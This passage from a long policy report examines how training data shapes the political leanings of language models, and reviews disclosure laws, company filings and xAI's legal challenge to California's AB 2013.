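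Tam next altered the models' internal activity to push them towards one party or the other. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when she pushed it towards attacks on President Biden, and a moral imperative when she pushed it towards progressive advocacy. The finished model's internal scores moved just as far, but it described the programmes neutrally both times. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place and disconnected it from the text the model writes.

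"Disconnected" may be too strong, because in an earlier experiment that Tam cites, pushing the finished model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some questions. The base model's scores are also hard to interpret, since Tam found the direction in the finished model. She studied only one small model from 2024. Still, the completions show that post-training can greatly change what a user reads.

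Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from tests that make a model either agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. That could explain why the finished Olmo 3 still leaned left on Ceron and colleagues' statements. But the test format can't be the whole explanation, because the *Post*'s questions allowed balanced answers and most of the models still gave many one-sided ones.

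Chinese models show how hard it is to separate the effect of training data from other causes. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their questions. The two models differ in their data, their post-training and the laws their developers must follow. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* says that training data, rather than regulation, could explain such gaps, but adds that the state also shapes the data by censoring what people publish. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reaches a similar conclusion about models from different regions.

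One result is hard to explain by training data alone. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan's sovereignty were more biased in English than in Chinese. If the mix of training text were the cause, the Chinese answers should have been at least as biased. The paper suggests that DeepSeek may have deliberately trained its model to promote the Chinese government's position to foreigners, but calls this speculative.

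### What a data disclosure could explain

Nobody can say what percentage of a model's politics comes from its data, and the question may not have a single answer. Suppose replacing one corpus with another moves a base model's stance on the minimum wage by 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. If post-training cuts the variation in the model's answers to a quarter, an ordinary user would see a change of 0.1. A user whose prompt gets around the post-training might see the full 0.4, and either number would be a fair measure of the data's effect.

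A disclosure would best predict a model's answers on subjects where one side supplies much of the text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, state-coordinated wording appears in 1.64 percent of documents overall but in up to 24 percent of those on some political subjects, so the overall figure is a poor guide to those subjects. For the same reason, an English corpus's overall left-to-right ratio is a weak basis for predicting an answer about the minimum wage.

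A list of sources would also not have revealed most of the Chinese material. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied or reused the wording. To find the rest, a reader would have needed the documents themselves or a developer willing to run the comparison.

Even a complete account of the pretraining data would leave much of a chatbot's behaviour unexplained, including why one company's model gives both sides of an issue and another's doesn't. The post-training data, which a developer could also disclose, would explain some of this. The model's answers also depend on its standing instructions and on what it infers about who is asking, which are separate from both kinds of data.

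Many chatbots retrieve web pages while answering, so an article can affect an answer even if the developer left it out of the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora and separately tests how retrieving such articles changes a model's responses.

A developer could make its data disclosure easier to interpret by also publishing how the base model and the finished model answer the same set of political questions. If both models leaned left on the minimum wage, the pretraining data would be a reasonable place to look for the cause. If only the finished model leaned left, post-training would be the more likely cause, provided that the base model's answers were coherent enough to score.

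## The case for disclosure and what laws have obtained so far

People who want developers to reveal their sources usually argue that the text a model learns from affects its answers, but users can't see what that text was. They say that if developers published it, users could choose between models, researchers could audit them, and anyone who found their side left out could object.

The experiments with partisan text and Chinese state media support the claim about answers, though post-training can hide or change what a model learned. That is enough for the argument, which only requires the data to be one important influence. The claim about users is also sound. They can test a model's answers, but they can't tell from the answers where a lean came from.

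Whether publication would help is harder to judge, because different readers need different information. Someone choosing a chatbot needs figures that every company calculates the same way. An auditor needs the documents, or counts with known error rates. A magazine that suspects a developer of excluding it only needs to look up its own web address. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which draws on evidence from nutrition labels, describes three ways disclosure rules can fail. The rules may not require the information their goals depend on, they may go unenforced, or the disclosures may change nothing.

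### Who is asking for disclosure

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* argues for disclosure from the right. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, argues that bias can enter through training text such as Wikipedia, through the people who rate a model's answers, and through the standing instructions that companies add. It wants companies to disclose, among other things, "the training data sources that shape model outputs", but it doesn't want the government to decide what a model's politics should be. Instead, customers who dislike a model's politics could switch to another, and plaintiffs could use the published documents in court.

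Yet none of the institute's five recommendations would require developers to list their training sources. Four would make developers publish a specification of how the model should behave, a safety plan, test methods and results, and reports of serious incidents. The fifth would protect whistleblowers. The specification would cover changes made in post-training, but not the text used in pretraining. The institute believes that Wikipedia's bias passes into models, but none of these documents would show how much Wikipedia a model had trained on. There is a reasonable case for these priorities, because customers can see how a model behaves from the results of a neutrality test, but would have to guess from a list of sources. However, the test results can't show whether Wikipedia influenced that behavior.

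Some of the institute's evidence is weaker than it looks. The institute reports that 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 orientation tests. Rozado's study used the same numbers of models and tests, but most of its models scored in the centre on one test. The institute also reports that right-leaning outlets account for less than 1 percent of the news citations in AI answers. Chatbots usually cite pages they look up while answering, so that figure is poor evidence about training data.

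PSG Consulting, whose crawler study suggested that the data leans right, called for regulation from a left-wing position. The two groups disagree about which way the data leans, and the same table of token counts by outlet would help settle the question for both.

Ceron and colleagues ask for less than either group. They want developers to document the political content of their data and how they filtered it. They don't ask for equal amounts of text from each side, so a developer could comply with a corpus of any leaning.

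Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, worry more about unannounced changes in the sources than about which way the sources lean. Reddit supplied an average of 3.83 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's searches between mid-July and early August 2026. By 14–17 August its share was 0.52 percent, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why. That example concerns pages a chatbot looks up, but they also give one about training data. In August, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including roughly 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale wasn't final when they wrote. If it goes through, a single developer may train on a record of American business that no outsider can inspect. Klonick and DiResta don't propose a disclosure law, but their examples suggest that one would need dated updates, because a summary published once would soon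 be wrong.

### What companies disclosed voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Training data was among the areas where companies were most secretive.

The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But six companies scored in both years also did worse: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Harder questions may explain part of that decline, but some of it was real, since some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

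The index is also a limited guide to political disclosure. Its indicators cover the five largest public datasets and the five largest sources of licensed data, for example, but none covers how the text divides politically. A company could score 100 without disclosing the leaning of its data. IBM scored highest, with 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM sells mostly to other companies rather than the public.

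These scores date from before California's law took effect and before the European Union could fine anyone.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the training data, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its 12 topics:

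- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data does for the system
- the kinds of data, and the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable
- whether the data includes copyrighted or other protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
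- when the developer collected the data and when it first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Only the information about sources and cleaning in the summaries could reveal much about politics. The law doesn't mention leaning or require developers to disclose what share of training each source supplied. California nevertheless argues in court that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from.

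The early filings don't help much with that. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared them and found that Anthropic's is more structured than OpenAI's, but neither company identifies a specific dataset. Both list general categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data. OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems together, so readers can't use it to compare OpenAI's own models with each other.

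In a Tech Policy Press article, supporters of the law compare it to the right to know what is in your breakfast cereal. The comparison fits the law's purpose, but "publicly available information" is much less specific than a cereal label, which has to name ingredients such as oats and sugar.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. To enforce it, the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, and it would have to argue that a vague summary doesn't count as a high-level one. AB 2013 remains in force while xAI challenges it in court.

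### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content for every general-purpose model they sell or release there, including open ones. They have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The template does require developers to list the top 10 percent of all the domain names they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the rule.

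For a large crawl, this would disclose a lot. A tenth of the domains in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied would be nearly 1.5 million names, more than enough to include every site with over 1,000 documents. Most well-known political outlets would be on such a list, and it would be worth asking why one was missing.

However, the list covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Public collections such as Common Crawl go in a different part of the template, where the developer only has to name them. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains.

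Other rules leave out more of what a reader would need to judge the leaning:

- **Small datasets.** A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of that type, measured by size and not by weight. For GPT-3, OpenAI could have left out Wikipedia, although it repeated Wikipedia's text several times in training.
- **Licensed text.** A developer has to say whether it has licensing agreements and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the publishers.
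- **Filtering.** The template asks how the developer removed illegal content, but excludes methods of selecting data to make a model more capable. A quality filter would normally be one of those.
- **Source weights.** The notice states that developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text, and the highest is anything above 10 trillion tokens.
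- **Retrieved pages.** The summary normally leaves out what a chatbot looks up while answering, so it would not have recorded the fall in Reddit's citations.

The domain rule is also unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported doubts about whether the 10 percent applies to each type of content or to all content together, and about how to measure size. If developers rank all content together by file size, video sites could push text-only newspapers down the list.

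The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, which explains many of these choices. A publisher wants to know whether a developer used its articles, not how heavily it weighted them. But the notice also lists research into a model's limitations as a purpose, and the weighting matters a great deal for research on ideological leaning.

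Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that honest domain lists would look nearly identical, because every major developer trains on all the public text it can get. If so, the lists wouldn't help a user choose between chatbots, but they would show that the differences between models come from weights, filters or post-training. The lists may still differ for news, because some newspapers admit one company's crawlers and block another's.

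### How companies have responded

The requirement to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In January 2026, before enforcement began, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

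By the time the AI Accountability Lab released *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), all six of those companies had published at least one summary. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page counted 80 summaries by early December and listed 46 models that the lab believed should have one but didn't. Four of those 46 are IBM's, although the company scored 95 on the transparency index. The lab may have missed some summaries, because companies often put them in obscure places.

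So enforcement, or the prospect of it, produced documents but apparently not the list of domains, which would be the most useful list for judging the training data's leaning. The AI Office is reportedly investigating compliance, and a fine for omitting that list would test the law more strongly than anything so far.

The lab also grades each summary. Small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the best grades, while the large American companies mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. These grades measure how well a document answers the template's questions, so they are a poor guide to political disclosure. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) treats the lack of a proper domain list as a serious fault but still gives the section on crawled data 73 percent for transparency, along with 24 percent for usefulness.

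### What two filings reveal

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the European market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Its first version is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after Gemini 3 Pro's release, although the template requires publication by the release date.

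| Information | What the template requires | OpenAI's answer | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links | Common Crawl | Four sectors: educational, government, legal, research |
| Largest crawled domains | Top 10% of names | Broad kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" | The same four sectors |
| Licensed publishers | Not required | None named | None named |
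| Models that wrote synthetic data | Names, if on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | The Gemini 3 family |
| Source weights | Not required | None | None |
| Political leaning | Not required | None | None |

Neither company mentions news, though the template gives it as an example of both a type of content and a type of website. OpenAI must have trained on some, because Common Crawl contains a lot of it. A reader who took the descriptions literally would think the training data was mostly patents, laws and textbooks.

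The most politically informative statement in OpenAI's filing is in an optional comments box. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply websites' opt-out signals to public datasets too, including those addressed to its own crawler, GPTBot. If a newspaper blocks GPTBot today, its articles might therefore disappear from OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl, even those that Common Crawl collected years earlier.

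That could change the balance considerably. Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets originally supplied equal amounts of text, and OpenAI removed every outlet that blocks GPTBot. At the blocking rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, the neutral share would fall from 33 to 19 percent, and there would be about 84 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats older articles, and some of the missing text could return through licensing. The gap between left and right also depends on how researchers rate the outlets, though the loss of neutral text doesn't. A researcher could not have guessed from Common Crawl alone that OpenAI's version might have less neutral text.

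It is also useful to know which models wrote the synthetic data. Anyone can give GPT-5.5 a political test, and in the one run by the *Washington Post*, it usually gave only left-leaning arguments. If OpenAI used it to write examples about policy, GPT-6 Astra could have picked up some of that lean. The filing mentions examples for coding, reasoning, safety and other purposes, so a reader can't tell whether any concerned politics.

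The *Post*'s results also allow a rough test of whether these summaries help users choose a model. Google's filing covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually gave both sides. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named Common Crawl as its only large public dataset and didn't properly list its domains. A user who read both summaries could not have predicted which model would be one-sided, and would have learned far more about that from the *Post*'s short test.

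Some smaller developers have produced better summaries with the template. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models full marks on public and crawled data. The team behind Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional field to explain that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Readers can use that description to work out what kind of politics to look for, although it doesn't measure leaning. However, these developers have less to hide from competitors, and Bielik's team was describing only the text it used to adapt an existing model.

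### Data and answers in American federal policy

The American federal government has paid much more attention to what models say than to what they learn from.

President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological neutrality applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications, test results or other relevant documents, and it doesn't have to list training sources. The budget office's procurement guidance of December 2025 includes data cards, or short descriptions of a dataset, among the documents that vendors can supply, so an agency might learn something about sources. But the guidance still focuses mainly on the model's answers, and what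 a vendor gives an agency need not be made public.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the agency argues that consumers expect truthful answers and don't expect "undisclosed ideological objectives" to distort them. A company that secretly steered its model could therefore be deceiving its customers. This proposal, too, is about a model's answers, and it treats training as one way a company might distort them.

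The FTC's reasoning gives companies a motive to disclose their aims, but not their training data. If a model unintentionally picked up a lean from ordinary web pages, the company would have no secret objective to reveal. The agency's examples all concern efforts to prevent discrimination or correct historical injustices, and it singles out Colorado's AI law. The same principle would also cover a company that secretly steered its model to the right.

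The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act is the only one of these measures that clearly covers both. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in the House in March 2026. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, it would require developers to summarize their training data sources, describe the data, and explain how they manage it. They would also have to explain what precautions are in place when a model answers questions on sensitive subjects, including elections. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

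The bill leaves the details to the FTC, which would consult other agencies. Don Beyer, its lead Democratic sponsor, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that he doesn't want companies to give away their "secret sauce". A rule written with that concern in mind could easily use the same broad categories as California's.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of the agency's role because critics accuse it of becoming politicised. That concern would be greater if the FTC required figures on ideological leaning, because someone would have to define left, right and the midpoint. Publishing counts for each policy, without an official midpoint, would avoid some of the problem.

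Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill would mainly create new grounds for suing AI companies. The America First Policy Institute, also on the right, instead counts lawsuits among the benefits of disclosure. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

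### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed disclosure of what is in a dataset may give little insight into why a developer included it or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then describe them as an orderly process, which hides the moments when someone could have decided differently. He gives the example of web crawlers. The large companies run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find and prioritize pages.

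Ai2's experiments support part of this. One of its mixtures cut the share of web pages about politics to about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. The researchers had chosen the mixture for its results on unrelated tests, but someone who saw only the cut might wrongly suspect Ai2 of suppressing political debate. A critic who knows the reason can make a useful objection, such as asking Ai2 to add a test of political balance.

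A company's reasons matter most when the complaint is about its intent. The FTC's theory of deception depends on what the company was trying to do, and a table of source weights can't prove that.

But many of the important findings about training data did not depend on knowing why developers had included particular text. Waight and colleagues traced state-media wording in a public corpus without asking why it was there, and probably nobody had decided to include it. The text can still influence a model, and a user who gets a slanted answer is no better off if the slant was accidental. For unintended leanings like this, knowing what the data contains is much more useful than knowing the developer's reasons for including it.

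Reasons are also easier to invent than totals. An outsider with the documents can recount them and catch a false total, but no outsider can check whether a company that says it chose a source for "quality" really had that motive. A legal duty to give reasons could produce pages of the same language that already fills the summaries, which Orr himself calls broad and vague.

Asking for records that developers made while choosing their training data would meet his objection better. Developers could publish the mixtures they tried, the tests they used to compare them, and the results. DeepMind did some of this for Gopher when it reported that it had tried seven combinations of sources. Such records would show which alternatives a developer had and what it gave up by rejecting them, and they would be harder to improve in hindsight than an explanation. Developers would also have to publish the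 source weights, because nobody can ask why a newspaper supplied a tenth of the training text without knowing that it did.

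## Why developers resist, and how strong their reasons are

xAI gave its reasons for keeping its training data secret in a lawsuit against California's AB 2013. It says the law takes its trade secrets, makes it speak against its will and is too vague to follow. Critics think secrecy also protects companies from copyright suits and embarrassment. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material, though that isn't evidence that any particular company is hiding either.

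A company may have both a good reason for secrecy and a bad one it doesn't mention, so suspecting its motives doesn't refute its stated reason. Each argument also applies only to some kinds of disclosure. For instance, a good reason to withhold documents may not justify withholding a count of them.

### xAI's trade secrets

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its data that, it says, reveals no trade secrets. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continues.

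The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, this protection can cover trade secrets. California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says its data sources, their sizes and its cleaning methods all qualify. It makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and limits who can open each dataset and for how long.

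xAI makes two arguments for its takings claim. The first is that the right to exclude others is the essence of a secret, so forcing its owner to publish it takes the property outright. The second is that even if a court instead weighs the owner's expectations, the economic damage and the character of the government's action, all three favour xAI. The company began developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law applies retroactively to models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that this retroactivity could strengthen the claim.

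xAI uses legal text as an example of what rivals might learn. Most developers would think of collecting it from the courts' own websites, but one might also use Justia, a legal information site, and train a better model as a result. If that developer had to name Justia, its rivals could use the site too.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had mostly described AI companies in general. xAI acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets, and it hadn't alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. But he also remarked that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).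 He therefore rejected the way xAI had argued its claim, and xAI could return with specifics.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from others. The objection is morally reasonable but legally weak because, as xAI points out, a court has held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

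A better reply is that the law requires only a high-level summary. LawAI explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for a specific recipe than for a general description, because a recipe lets competitors copy the product. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to show why publishing a similar one would harm it more than them.

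However, neither summary identifies a specific dataset. They show that a company can comply without revealing secrets only if answers this vague count as compliance. If the law survives under that interpretation, it will be little use to anyone studying political leaning.

### Making a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, even when it only requires them to state facts. Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on which of three tests a court applies:

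- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling public interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly, without demanding more than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It applies when a company must disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. The rule must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and must not be unduly burdensome.

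xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that the law dictates the content of its speech, and that California wants to influence what models say by targeting the data they learn from. It quotes a legislative analysis that mentions "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It also cites a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

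Bernal disagreed. PPC Land reports that he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He noted that the phrase about biased data came from a labour federation's advocacy, not from the statute or a legislator. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

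xAI also complained that it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal found it too early to accept that claim, and observed that xAI uses the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. xAI has a point about length, though. It fears that companies will disclose too much to be safe, but so far the vague wording has allowed them to disclose very little.

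### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's argument that information which helps consumers choose a model is "classic commercial speech". In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation takes California's side. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products.

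Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, also relies on the comparison with food labels. It points out that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that the data was secret. However, the comparison partly helps xAI. A food company must list its ingredients, usually in order of weight, but can keep most of the exact quantities and its method secret. A similar label for a language model would list its sources from largest to smallest without giving their exact sizes.

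California argues that the training data summaries help people trace a system's biases. That argument makes the summaries sound more useful to consumers, but it also supports xAI's suspicion that the state cares about the viewpoints of xAI's models.

The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and that the court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins the appeal.

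### Would a political rating be harder to defend?

A political rating would probably be much harder to defend as factual disclosure than a list of sources. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology say that a disclosure counts as factual if it is "literally true" and not misleading, and that it must not make a company take sides in a heated political controversy. "We collected four million pages from this newspaper" meets both conditions. "Our training data leans left" depends on which classifier is used and where the political midpoint is set, and people dispute both.

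In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate some kinds of contentious content. The court held that a company's existing rules might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those rules were not. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault draws on the ruling to argue that a law requiring AI developers to speculate about potential bias would make them "express a view" and would probably be unconstitutional.

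A recent ruling on climate reporting offers another comparison. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit decided in November 2026 that California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Before the ruling, JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* explained that a risk report pushes a company to choose its own assumptions, time horizons and thresholds. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* described an emerging line between compelled data and compelled narrative.

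A political rating requires similar choices. Expressing it as a number may not be enough to protect it, since indirect emissions are also reported as a number.

Legislators could lower the risk by requiring developers to report a test result instead of a verdict on the data's leanings. A developer could truthfully report that "a named model, following these instructions, labelled 3.84 percent of our sample left and 2.17 percent right" even if some of the labels were wrong. But users couldn't compare the results if every developer chose its own test. The state could solve that by defining left and right itself, but it would then be choosing the midpoint between them, which is close to what xAI accuses California of doing.

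The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each of xAI's claims would be against different requirements. Courts haven't ruled on most of them.

| What a law might require | Trade-secret claim | Compelled-speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of data | Weak | Weak |
| Names of public websites crawled | Fairly weak | Weak |
| The weight of each source | Strong | Fairly weak |
| Document counts from a stated labelling method | Weak | Moderate |
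| A political rating on the state's own scale | Weak | Strong |

A company can object to nearly any useful disclosure, but not always on the same ground, because the disclosures that would reveal most about its training recipe are mostly plain facts, and the most contentious ones would reveal very little to a rival. These objections come from the US Constitution, so they don't apply to European rules or voluntary disclosures.

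### Copyright suits

Writers and publishers have sued several AI companies for training on their work without permission. The companies mainly rely on fair use, an American rule that allows some unlicensed copying, and the courts haven't settled how it applies to AI training. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked to appeal a ruling that Meta's training was fair, arguing that judges had reached different answers. Another appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup. The court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in AI cases almost immediately.

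Orr believes these suits have encouraged companies to keep their data secret, though xAI does not give that motive in its motion. Perault openly makes a related argument, that rules about disclosing copyrighted works seem designed to influence the pending cases.

The companies reasonably argue that a disclosure rule could make them hand evidence to their opponents before any court has decided that they did something wrong. American law generally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so a list of 100,000 registered books could lead to a claim for $75 million or more. Even a company that expected to win would have to pay for its defence.

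The public has little reason to protect a company from copyright lawsuits that might succeed. Disclosure would cost a company that trained its model lawfully some legal fees, but copyright owners have a right to know if a company used their work unlawfully. Secrecy mainly hinders owners who don't know whether their work was used. It does less to stop those who have already sued, because courts can let their lawyers examine the data under an order not to publish it.

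Copyright is a stronger reason not to release the documents themselves, since distributing complete books or articles could be a further infringement. It also gives companies a practical motive to withhold lists of titles and sites. But it is no reason to withhold the number of documents with each political leaning, the share of text on each topic, or the weights of broad groups of sources, because nobody could use those figures to find out whether a particular book was included.

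### How much rivals would gain

A company that paid to find good data has a fair complaint if its rivals can copy the result for free, whatever the courts decide about trade secrets. Such copying would also give developers less reason to look for new sources. xAI says that competitors would immediately try to acquire any data they lacked, and that even the size of its datasets would show them where their own fell short.

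The argument that disclosure would help competitors is least convincing for public web pages. Every large developer can crawl the same newspapers, and Open Future expects that honest lists of the domains they use would look nearly identical. Naming a licensed archive or a privately assembled collection would reveal more.

Source weights would reveal even more, because developers run experiments to choose them. A rival could run its own experiments, though finding weights for a leading commercial model would presumably cost far more than the searches academics have run on small models.

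Secrets also lose value as companies replace their models. xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. If it had published Grok-2's source weights a year after that model's release, two newer models would have been available. The weights could still have been useful to a rival, since xAI may have reused some of the data. Delayed disclosure would also suit researchers better than ordinary users, many of whom would have stopped using a model by the time they learned about its data.

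Developers' fear of being copied is a good reason to delay publishing detailed source weights and filtering methods. It is a poor reason to withhold the names of public websites, and it hardly applies to totals showing how much of the data leans each way. People who learn which sources count most could also try to manipulate those sources, which is another reason to withhold or delay the weights of individual sources, though not those of large groups.

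### The burden on small firms

Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it gains if they avoid the cost of new rules. Perault argues on its behalf that a large company can hand a disclosure to its legal department, whereas a startup may have no lawyers. Penalties for mistakes make even a simple form expensive to complete safely, and each state may require a different form. He expects this to leave the market with fewer, larger companies.

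Instead, he proposes a short fact sheet called "AI Model Facts". It could list the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the company's headquarters, a link to the terms of service, and the model's results on standard tests. The sheet would not identify the model's sources or their leaning.

Perault's argument is strongest for firms that adapt someone else's model. AB 2013 covers anyone who substantially modifies a model, and Popular AI notes that it has no exemption based on company size. A five-person startup can't describe a corpus that the original developer kept secret. Perault would place the duty on the original developer, which seems right.

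The argument is weaker for a company that trains a large model from scratch. Labelling a large sample of its corpus and checking the labels by hand would take less than two months of one employee's time. Some smaller European developers have also published better summaries than the largest American developers have.

A size threshold would solve most of the problem. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt startups. The draft bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require safety plans only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. Both proposals concern safety, but a threshold would work the same way for disclosing the political content of training data. It wouldn't help xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

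The Open Markets Institute, which supports AB 2013, takes nearly the opposite view from Perault on competition, saying that disclosure can help reveal market concentration. A rule with a threshold could do that without adding to startups' costs.

### Political attack and misleading scores

Critics can use any figure a developer publishes against it. People disagree about where the political midpoint lies, so the left and the right could both use the same figure to call the corpus biased. With American officials already pressing companies about biased answers, publishing nothing may seem safer.

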